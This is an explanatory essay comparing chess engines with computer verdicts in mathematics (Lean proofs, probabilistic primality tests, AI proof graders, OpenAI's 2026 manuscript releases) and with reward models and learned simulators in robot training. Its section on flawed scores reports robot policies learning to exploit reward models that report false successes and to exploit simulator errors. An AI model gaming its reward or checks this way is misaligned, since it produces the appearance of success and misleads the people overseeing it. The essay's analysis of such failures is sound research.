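Mathematicians insist on reasons more than chess players do. A chess player benefits from finding the best move even if he can't explain it, but a mathematician who announces a theorem without a proof has normally achieved little. A proof is a written reason, but mathematicians could still use a computer as an oracle, because it can confirm that a proof is valid when nobody has read it. Programs now make other judgements too, such as whether a problem is worth attempting.

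### Four verdicts and what would settle them

The easiest verdict to check is that a *formal proof* is valid. A formal proof spells out every step in a language such as Lean, and a small trusted program checks that each step follows the rules. Once the proof is written in this form, checking it usually takes seconds to hours. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the company's model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17.

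Mathematicians normally write informal proofs, which leave out steps that an expert can fill in. An informal proof is either correct or not, but finding out can take years. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack equal spheres. After several years the referees said they were 99 per cent certain it was right. Hales and his colleagues completed a formal proof in 2014.

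A mathematician may also want to know whether an unproved statement is probably true. Only a proof or a disproof would settle the question, and mathematicians may never find either. Even a great deal of evidence can be misleading. The logarithmic integral, a standard formula for estimating the number of primes below *x*, slightly overestimates the number for every large *x* that anyone has checked. In 1914 J. E. Littlewood proved that it sometimes underestimates the number, and later calculations suggest that this first happens near 10^316.

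There is no agreed ground truth for whether a problem or an approach is promising. An approach that leads to a proof was evidently worth trying, but one that fails may have been worth trying too, because the mathematician may have given up a week too early or the failed attempt may contain an idea that someone else needs.

Judgements that something is probably true or promising are the closest to a chess engine's score, which estimates how a position will turn out without proving it. The verdict that a formal proof is valid is more like the exact answer in a tablebase.

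### A proof that nobody could read

Philosophers began arguing about computer verdicts in mathematics after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Appel and Haken showed that a smallest counterexample would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then took about 1,200 hours to check that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest counterexample, which nobody could do by hand.

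In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what counts as a proof. Mathematicians had always expected a proof to be *surveyable*, meaning that a person could read through and check it. Because this proof was not surveyable, he concluded that the theorem rested partly on an experiment, the running of a computer.

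Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon. Simon proves many important theorems, then begins to announce results, saying only that he has checked them. The others come to accept "Simon says" as a step in their own proofs. Tymoczko thought that "by computer" has the same logical form but differs in how much evidence there is for trusting the authority. Simon's followers trust him because of his record, just as chess players trust an engine because of its record.

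Tyler Burge replied in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He held that people are entitled to accept an intelligible statement that is presented to them as true, unless they have reasons for doubt. On his account, seeing a computer's output only gives them access to the statement and isn't part of their justification for believing it. They can therefore know the theorem independently of experience, even though they relied on a computer to prove it.

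Even if Burge is right, the believer can't say why four colours are enough. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the controversy arose because mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that it had little to do with doubts about the theorem or the proof.

Early in his career, Thurston proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, faster than other mathematicians could understand them. He wrote that people then left the field, partly because his papers were hard for outsiders to follow and partly because they heard he was solving all the remaining problems. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into giving others the background they needed to take part.

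In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem. Anyone who doubts the theorem can now rely on a small checking program that mathematicians also use for many other proofs, rather than on software written for this one. This answers the worry about errors but does little to address Thurston's worry that a computer proof doesn't help people understand why the theorem is true.

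### Evidence that falls short of proof

A computer can also give a verdict with a known risk of error. The Miller–Rabin test, from the 1970s, checks whether a large number is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself.

To test whether 91 is prime, the tester picks a random whole number *a* from 1 to 90 and finds the remainder when *a*^45 is divided by 91. If 91 were prime, *a*^90 would leave a remainder of 1, by a theorem of Fermat's. Since *a*^90 is the square of *a*^45, the remainder of *a*^45 would then have to be 1 or 90, because for a prime, only 1 and the prime minus 1 have squares that leave 1. With *a* = 2, the remainder of 2^45 is 57, so 91 isn't prime.

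Mathematicians can prove that 91 is composite without mentioning its factors, 7 and 13, by showing that it lacks a property every prime has. For a number with 600 digits, a computer can do this in a fraction of a second even when nobody can find a factor.

The test can miss a composite number, however. With *a* = 10, the remainder of 10^45 is 90, so 91 passes. This happens for 18 of the 90 possible choices. When the number minus 1 can be halved more than once, the test checks further remainders in the same way, and mathematicians have proved that no odd composite number passes for more than a quarter of the choices. A composite number therefore passes *k* independent random rounds with probability at most

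4^(−*k*)

For *k* = 20 this is about 9 in 10 trillion.

That figure is the chance that a composite number would pass, which is different from the chance that a number that passed is composite. The second chance also depends on where the number came from. Only about one in 1,150 odd numbers with 1,000 digits is prime, so if the tester picks such a number at random and it passes 20 rounds, the bound on the chance that it is composite is about 1,150 times higher, or roughly one in a billion. After one round, the bound would allow nearly 290 composites for every prime among the numbers that pass, although in practice most composites fail far more often than the bound requires. A number taken from a list of known composites is composite however many rounds it passes.

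For any odd composite number, a single round of the Miller–Rabin test has at most a one-in-four chance of failing to detect that it is composite. Repeating the test with fresh random choices therefore makes an error increasingly unlikely, whatever kind of number is tested. By contrast, a chess engine may misjudge all fortresses of a certain kind, and running it again won't help.

Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997) that mathematicians have no good reason to reject such evidence if their goal is to know which statements are true. They accept long informal proofs that are more likely to contain a mistake than a composite number is to pass 20 rounds of the test. His argument is hard to fault on a reliabilist view.

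Kenny Easwaran argues in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) that mathematicians also want a proof to be *transferable*, meaning that an expert should be able to become convinced just by considering it. A paper that reports 20 passed rounds isn't transferable. Its author could have tried hundreds of choices of *a* and printed only the 20 that the number passed, so readers have to trust that the choices were random. Readers can rerun the test with their own random numbers, but then they are relying on their own evidence and not on the paper.

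By this standard, a chess engine's score gives a reader even less assurance, because it has no proven limit on its error. A Lean proof gives much more, because a stranger can run the checker on it without trusting the author. But computers can exchange and check proofs this way without any person understanding them.

### Programs that guide the search for a proof

Computers have searched for proofs since the beginning of AI. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) describes the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that proved 38 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics.

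DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, searches for Lean proofs much as AlphaZero searches for chess moves. A neural network suggests the next step and estimates how many steps the proof still needs, and the program spends more time on the branches that look closest to completion. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. A second program solved the geometry problem, and together they reached the silver-medal standard.

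AlphaProof's estimate is a learned value function, the closest thing in mathematics to a chess score, but nobody has to believe it. A wrong estimate may make the program waste time or miss a proof, but Lean will still reject any false proof.

In other work, people had to find the proof themselves. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network trained to predict a knot's signature, an algebraic quantity, from its geometric measurements. The network was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance, which suggested a previously unknown connection between the two.

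The researchers then found that three measurements affected the prediction most. Mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured a simple relation between it and the signature. They found counterexamples, corrected the conjecture and proved the corrected version. The network had helped them find the relation, but they no longer needed its verdict once they had the proof. Chess players rarely find an argument that can replace an engine's verdict on a quiet move.

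### Programs that grade proofs

Most mathematics is still informal, so mathematicians would benefit from a program that could reliably tell whether an informal proof is correct. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck et al., 2025) compared language models' judgements with human graders' on proofs of competition problems. The best general model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right about 85 per cent of the time, and a human grader about 90 per cent. Later models are probably better, but research proofs are much harder to judge than answers to competition problems.

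How far a mathematician should trust a pass from such a grader depends on how many of the proofs are good. Take a grader that is right in 85 per cent of cases, for correct and incorrect proofs alike:

| Out of 1,000 proofs | Correct proofs passed | Incorrect proofs passed | Share of passed proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 are correct | 85 | 135 | 39% |
| 800 are correct | 680 | 30 | 96% |

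Running the grader 20 times on the same proof wouldn't help as much as 20 rounds of the Miller–Rabin test. If the proof contains a false step that looks standard, the model may overlook it every time.

Even the people who run the strongest models have had trouble judging their output. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave AI models a week to solve ten research-level problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correct answers to these problems are hard to confirm without expert review. OpenAI at first thought its answer to the second problem was probably right, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians examined it.

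### Programs that judge what is interesting

Attempts to score mathematical interest are much older than language models. In 1976 Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that started from about a hundred basic concepts and invented new ones. It scored each concept's worth and worked on whatever ranked highest, using some 240 rules of thumb. One rule was that a concept is interesting if it unexpectedly turns out to be the same as another. AM arrived at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but later produced little of value. Critics questioned how much of its success came from Lenat's reading of its output.

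Tsoukalas and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, had a language model write the scoring rules, and judged the rules by how many known concepts a program rediscovered when using them. This gives the scores a kind of ground truth, but it rewards agreement with what mathematicians already find interesting, so a rule that pointed towards something valuable and unfamiliar would get no credit for it.

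*Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, a 2025 report by the research group Epoch AI, lists making interesting conjectures among the activities the group couldn't assess.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, most of them written by an unreleased model. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive chatbot service. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

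One remarkable claim concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important points where the zeta function equals zero lie on the line where a number's real part is 1/2. A manuscript claims that none of these points has a real part above 7/8. Earlier results had ruled out only a region that keeps getting thinner further up the plane. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question about how hard some problems are for computers. None of the manuscripts solves any of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a prize of a million dollars each.

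About 42 per cent of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family counts as one main result, roughly 156 had a formal proof and 216 did not. OpenAI warned that the results without a formal proof might contain errors, and called the manuscripts raw research data.

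The first errors came to light within a day of release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other papers. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI attributed the corrections to an internal audit, while Infobae reports that the three withdrawals came after experts found a significant error.

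These 17 papers make up 2.4 per cent of the release. The true share with errors could be much higher, because nobody had time to examine most of the papers in those first days. A random sample would be more informative. If experts checked 60 randomly chosen unformalised results and found no serious errors, they could say with about 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 20 of all such results has one.

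Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expects most results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He is concerned about those that Lean hasn't checked.

### How mathematicians received them

Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote that a person who had proved the Riemann result would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Michael Douglas of Harvard spoke of a new era. Other mathematicians could hardly read the papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that those he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

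In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among those solved, tried to read the paper, and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had already released, about the results, and it called at least one of the prominent ones "a serious hallucination". That verdict may be wrong, and someone who can't follow the paper has little basis for choosing between GPT-5.6 Sol and the model that produced the results.

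Mathematicians had already objected to such releases. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* reports that on 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal signed a statement that AI companies harm mathematics by using its open problems as benchmarks. OpenAI then consulted an independent advisory group of nine mathematicians, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that the group had asked companies to publish all prompts and reasoning and to stop testing closed models on hard research problems. OpenAI published summaries of the reasoning for ten results and continued the tests. The group called the release the beginning of human understanding of the work, not its completion.

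Members of the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. The association's *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) rejects the claim that the release advances mathematics and urges mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, reposted the statement on his blog as a guest post.

These objections are mostly about understanding, credit and power, so a Lean proof for every manuscript wouldn't resolve them. The objectors also care about errors, but they would object to an error-free release too.

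### What a Lean certificate leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the theorem mathematicians have in mind. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) makes this point about an earlier OpenAI release. Small conventions can cause mismatches. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural-number arithmetic, and a translator who forgets this may write a statement that looks right but is false or easier to prove than the intended theorem.

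The written paper may also differ from the formal proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the accompanying paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* explains. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

If Hansen is right, a reader of the paper is much like a chess player reading a language model's commentary on an engine's move. The verdict is probably true, but the explanation isn't what the computer checked. The paper's argument could be wrong even if the theorem is right.

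On 26 October OpenAI claimed results on three more famous problems. One was about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics. OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense, which is half of another Millennium problem. Five physicists at first kept the 1,147-page manuscript private to check it. After they released it, Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that in their assessments they mainly checked whether the Lean code agrees with the claims in words. He denies that the manuscript solves half of the problem and sees in it few of the new ideas that a solution needs. He was writing soon after the release, so others may judge it differently. Lean can't settle the disagreement over what the theorem amounts to.

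### Experts' own verdicts on unproved statements

Some of the new results contradict what specialists expected. The Exponential Time Hypothesis sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems, and computer scientists had long assumed it was true. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have disproved it. In May 2026 an earlier model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

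If the disproof of the hypothesis holds up, these are two cases in which experts were wrong about what was probably true. They don't show how often experts are wrong, because a surprising disproof gets more attention than a proof of what everyone believed. To measure that, somebody would have to record what specialists expect about a large set of open problems, along with the model's own estimates, before any model attempts them. This would also test the model's calibration, since about 70 per cent of the statements that a well-calibrated model rates 70 per cent likely should turn out to be true. But the test would cover only statements that someone manages to settle, and these may be the easier ones.

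### How far the comparison with chess holds

In chess, an opponent can refute a bad judgement within a few moves, but a mathematician has no opponent and may follow a poor line of attack for years before giving up. Mathematicians do have competitors, though. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao wrote that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026). He fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions. A judgement that a direction is promising could then lose its value as soon as a mathematician shares it.

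Whether a direction is promising also depends on who will pursue it, just as a chess position that an engine wins may be a poor choice for a club player. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, says in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* that AI often gets its most surprising results by persisting with paths that people dismissed as not worth their time. Those people may have been right about their own time, since a graduate student with three years to finish a thesis can't try everything, while OpenAI's model could attempt about 4,000 problems.

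That evaluation is the closest thing mathematics has to the thousands of games that give a chess score its meaning. If a program had ranked the 4,000 problems beforehand, researchers could have compared the ranking with what the model solved. They would also need to know which problems it failed to solve, and Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish those. But a ranking could accurately predict which problems that model can solve in a few hours and still be a poor guide to which problems matter.

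OpenAI's model may already be choosing some of its own problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specialised, or so contrary to expert opinion, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect the model posed some itself. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's question about this.

Mathematicians also have no equivalent of winning by which to compare qualities such as elegance and usefulness. A chess engine can compare a safer king with an extra pawn because both affect the result of the game. In *What is good mathematics?* (2007), Tao listed more than twenty qualities that can make a piece of mathematics good, including insight, elegance, usefulness and depth, and said that the list was incomplete.

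In *Some thoughts on automation and mathematical research* (2024), the Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh imagines a program called Aleph(0) that becomes far better than people at finding proofs. He points out that mathematicians' sense of what is important is closely tied to their sense of what is difficult. A theorem that experts failed to prove for fifty years seems important partly for that reason. If a program can prove it in three hours, mathematicians will need other grounds for deciding what deserves attention, and a program's score for how interesting a result is could become one of them.

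Mathematicians can still come to understand a program's result themselves. OpenAI asked several mathematicians, including Gowers and Will Sawin, to check the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. Sawin then improved on the model's construction, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Leading experts gave this one proof their full attention, but they can't do the same for 372 families of results at once. They will have to choose which to study first, and some may ask a program for advice.

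A wrong judgement about whether a problem is promising would be hard to notice. A chess player who doubts an engine can play the move it rejected and see how the game continues. But if mathematicians trust a program's rating that a problem isn't worth their time, nobody works on the problem, and they never find out whether the rating was wrong.

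## Could engineers come to rely on such verdicts in robotics?

A robotics engineer can usually tell whether a robot has succeeded at a task, such as folding a shirt, by looking at the result. It is harder to tell which of the robot's movements helped. A task that lasts several minutes can involve thousands of small motions, and the one that ruined it may have looked fine at the time. Engineers therefore train programs to score what a robot is doing, and some already use these scores to train robots without anyone reviewing each score.

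### From camera images to a score

Roboticists call the program that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands a *policy*. A second program provides the score. It is called a *value function* if it predicts how the rest of the task will go, like the network in a chess engine, and a *reward model* if it scores what the robot has done so far. Researchers don't always distinguish the two. *VICTR* (2026), for example, uses "value" for an estimate of how much of the task is complete.

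In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe a value function that their company, Physical Intelligence, used to train robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. They call the training method Recap. A person first labels each attempt as a success or a failure. Every step scores −1 until the attempt ends, and a failure adds a large penalty. At any moment, the value function should predict the total score from then to the end, which in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left.

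The value function takes the camera images and the instruction as input. It divides the possible values into 201 ranges, gives each a probability and outputs the average. A situation from which the robot often fails therefore gets a low value, even if the robot is quick when it succeeds.

Nobody labels the individual motions, so it is hard to tell which one caused a failure. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. If the robot picks it up at a bad angle, it may struggle to insert it later. A good value function should drop at the grasp, where the mistake was made, even though nothing goes visibly wrong until the insertion.

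### Forty steps worse than expected

Recap scores a stretch of motion by its *advantage*, which compares the prediction before the stretch with what happened afterwards:

advantage = rewards during the stretch + value after − value before

Suppose that near the end of a task the predicted value is −120, meaning the robot should need about 120 more steps. Ten steps later the predicted value is −150. Adding the reward of −10 for those ten steps gives −160, which is 40 worse than the first prediction, so the advantage is −40. If everything had gone as predicted, the second value would have been −110 and the advantage zero.

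The robot's arms receive 50 commands a second. If each command counts as one step, those ten steps lasted a fifth of a second, and an engineer watching may have seen no mistake. The cloth may have started to slip, or a shadow may have looked like a fold to the network. The two values don't show which. (Recap itself looks 50 steps ahead when it trains a robot for a particular task.)

As in chess, the values depend on who continues the task. A prediction of −120 is an estimate for the robots and people whose attempts the network learned from. A robot that recovers easily would lose fewer steps after a bad grasp. Amin and colleagues therefore retrain the value function after each round of attempts.

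### How the scores train a robot

Recap labels each stretch "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" and trains the policy on all of them, labels included. When the robot is in use, it receives the positive label and produces the kind of motion that had that label in training, so it no longer needs the value function.

A negative label doesn't necessarily mean a mistake. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40 per cent of the data from the robot's own attempts counts as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, which the robot already folded reliably but slowly, they counted only about 10 per cent as positive.

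They also mention systems that use scores more like a chess engine does, where the policy proposes several motions and the score helps determine which one the robot carries out.

On espresso and the hardest laundry task, learning from the robots' own attempts more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failures. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts raised the hourly completion rate by half. Assembling boxes took more data, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections in each round. Its hourly completion rate fell after the first round, then reached twice its original level after the second.

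In a stricter laundry test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which it had often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts with no human corrections, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

These results show that the labels are useful on average, but not that any particular score of −40 is right. Amin and colleagues also plot the value during several attempts, and it drops when a viewer can see something go wrong. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test the scores an engineer would most need help with, those for moments when she sees nothing wrong.

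Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the company's newer model, a single general one, performs as well as specialists trained for individual tasks.

### Scoring progress from video

Recap still needs a person to label every attempt. Many researchers want a *vision-language model*, which takes images as well as text, to do this instead. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) found that such a model estimates progress poorly when given video frames in order, because neighbouring frames are so similar. Shuffling the frames forces the model to estimate how far through the task each one is, and this method worked on more than 300 real tasks without any robot training.

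Other groups train the model on robot videos, most of which show successes. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates failures by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failed attempt to clean the pot. It also creates failures by cutting successful videos short. The trained model scores each attempt from 1 to 5.

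Researchers tested 22 models on 2,831 robot attempts with scores that people had checked. Their own model had the lowest average error, at 0.67 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 0.81, but its error ranged from 0.28 on one set of videos to 1.37 on another, depending on the robot and the scene. Newer models may do better.

Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm with rewards from different sources and ran 20 trials of each result:

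| Source of the reward | Success moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Success opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The person's lead over RoboReward on the first task, 15 successes to 10, could easily be chance. RoboReward's lead over Gemini on that task, 10 to 2, is less likely to be chance.

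Reward models often learn progress from elapsed time, so the middle frame of a successful video is labelled 50 per cent complete. That label is wrong if the robot spent the first half fumbling, and a failed attempt has no completed task to measure progress against. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (*Robometer*, 2026) therefore also trained their model to predict which of two attempts was better, which let them use failed attempts and videos that they had partly rewound. Their dataset contains more than a million attempts by 21 kinds of robot.

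In one test by Liang and colleagues, training with Robometer's rewards raised a robot's success rate from 20 to 85 per cent, while training with RoboReward's raised it to 55 per cent. RoboReward had often given the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Anyone watching could have corrected those scores. Liang and colleagues were testing a rival's model on tasks they had chosen, and again there were only 20 trials.

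They also tested how well Robometer detected failures in 100 attempts, 70 of which had failed. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of failures caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Robometer averaged 0.81, scoring 0.94 for moving a banana but 0.58 for folding a towel.

A reward model can also inherit another's errors. The estimator in *VICTR* learned from progress scores generated by another reward model, Robo-Dopamine, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence that they are right, as it is for Stockfish and Leela.

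Some newer models write out their reasoning before they give a score, according to *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026). An engineer can check this reasoning against the video, but even if it describes the scene accurately, it may not have affected the score.

### Trying out a policy in a simulated world

Engineers can also test a policy in a learned simulator, often called a *world model*. The simulator predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's next commands. The policy reacts to the predicted images, and the process repeats. A person or a vision-language model then watches the video and decides whether the robot succeeded.

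Chess engines and robot simulators both look ahead, but the rules of chess determine exactly where the pieces will be after each move, while a simulator can only estimate whether a cup will slip.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compared a Google DeepMind simulator with more than 1,600 real trials, using eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

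They also tested one policy in changed scenes, with coloured cloths, distracting soft toys or unfamiliar objects to pick up. The simulator correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would cause the most trouble. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

People scored those videos, but two later systems used a language model as the judge and reported even higher correlations with real success rates. *RoboWorld* (2026) reached 0.989 for eight policies, using only 100 hours of computation on a high-end graphics processor. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reached 0.983 for six policies, each tested in the same 90 situations.

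A high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted rates are right. Suppose four policies really succeed 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the time, and a simulator predicts 15, 25, 35 and 45. The correlation is 1, but the simulator predicts that the best policy will fail more often than it succeeds. Engineers could use this simulator to choose the best of the four policies, but not to decide whether that policy is ready for a factory.

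Other simulators err in the opposite direction. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing simulators tended to show the task completed even after the robot missed its grasp. The paper's training method reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulation rather than real robots.

Even the ranking of policies can depend on how much computation the engineers allow. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some simulators ranked two policies in the wrong order when they used only two steps to generate each prediction.

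Unlike a score alone, a simulated video can show an engineer how a policy fails. In one of the DeepMind videos, the policy was supposed to put a pink brush in a bowl but went for a banana. An engineer can state that as a reason for the failure and check it on the real robot. In another video, the policy was told to grab a red block quickly, and the gripper touched a person's hand. The team reproduced this behaviour with props.

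The videos can also contain obvious errors, such as an object that appeared from nowhere in one. A slight error in friction would be much harder to notice, and could change whether the simulated robot keeps hold of the cup.

### When a robot learns to exploit a flawed score

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained on an assembly task, Assemble-Nut, using only a vision-language model's rewards. The model often reported success before the task was complete. The policy learned to produce those false successes and never learned to do the task.

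A reward model can look accurate and still cause this. Suppose the robot has to fit a nut over a peg, and the reward model's only mistake is to pass attempts that leave the nut resting on top. In the first 1,000 attempts, the robot fits the nut 20 times and leaves it on top 10 times. The model judges 99 per cent of the attempts correctly, but a third of the attempts it passes are failures. If leaving the nut on top is easier, training will make it more common. Eventually the model could pass every attempt even though the robot never fits the nut over the peg.

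Training a robot with a reward model amounts to a search for the model's weaknesses, even though nobody intends it, much like the deliberate search by the programs that beat KataGo at Go. If the robot learns only from the reward model, nothing else can correct the model's errors. AlphaZero also learned partly from its own value estimates, but the rules of chess decided the result of every game, and those results could correct the estimates. In Recap, a person labels each attempt, and those labels provide the correction.

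Training inside a learned simulator carries a similar risk. *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that a policy may exploit the simulator's errors and learn actions that don't work on a real robot. *WoVR* (2026) adds that as the policy changes, it starts to act in ways the simulator hasn't learned to predict, and proposes to keep updating the simulator to match the policy.

### Why a robot's score is harder to check than an engine's

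Chess programmers can settle small differences by playing tens of thousands of games. An engineer would need roughly 430 trials each of an old and a new robot policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 90 to 95 per cent. Many of the comparisons above rest on 20 trials. Amin and colleagues allow up to ten minutes for a box, and at ten minutes a trial each policy would run for three days without a break.

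Checking the score of a single motion is harder still, because an engineer can't restore an earlier situation as easily as a chess player can reset a board. The −40 in the example covers ten steps, or a fifth of a second. To check it, she would have to restart the robot many times from the situation before those steps and many times from the situation after them. If the time to finish varies with a standard deviation of 60 steps, she would need about 35 runs from each to have the same chance of detecting a difference of 40. Before every run, someone would have to put the cloth back with the wrinkles it had in that situation.

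Conditions also change more than in chess, where a position is the same in any room. A robot's value function depends on what the cameras see, which changes with the lighting, the table and the shirt. As the results for GPT-5 show, a good record on one robot and scene may be weak evidence of reliability on another.

A chess engine's mistake usually loses a player half a point or a point. A robot that continues because a failure detector missed something could break a laptop or hurt someone. Engineers can test for such cases in simulation, but if the simulator wrongly shows a safe outcome, they have no reason to look further.

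The engineer has an advantage over the chess player because people still fold shirts better than robots do. She therefore has no general reason to think that a value function judges folding better than she does. But Physical Intelligence trained its value function on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, so the function may predict how long a robot will take after a certain grasp more accurately than someone who has watched a few hundred attempts. There seems to be no published test of this.

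### Does anyone defer to these scores yet?

In one sense, engineers already use such verdicts as an oracle. Recap uses a huge number of them, each about a short stretch of motion, and nobody could give a reason for most of them. Engineers accept them because training with them works.

Engineers don't seem to accept such verdicts over their own judgement. When a person takes over from the robot to correct a mistake, Recap labels the person's motions positive whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always make good corrections. Lee and colleagues call the person who labels successes in their experiment an "oracle", and treat that person's rewards as the standard for the models to reach. We lack evidence that any engineer has thought a motion was fine, seen a low score and changed her mind.

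Engineers may first defer to a simulator when choosing which policies to try on real robots, because simulated trials use no robot time. If a simulator ranks 50 policies and a team tests only the top five, the real trials will show which of those it overrated, but not which of the other 45 it underrated. The team could test a few of the rejected policies at random to see how often the simulator is wrong, though this would use some of the robot time the simulator was supposed to save.
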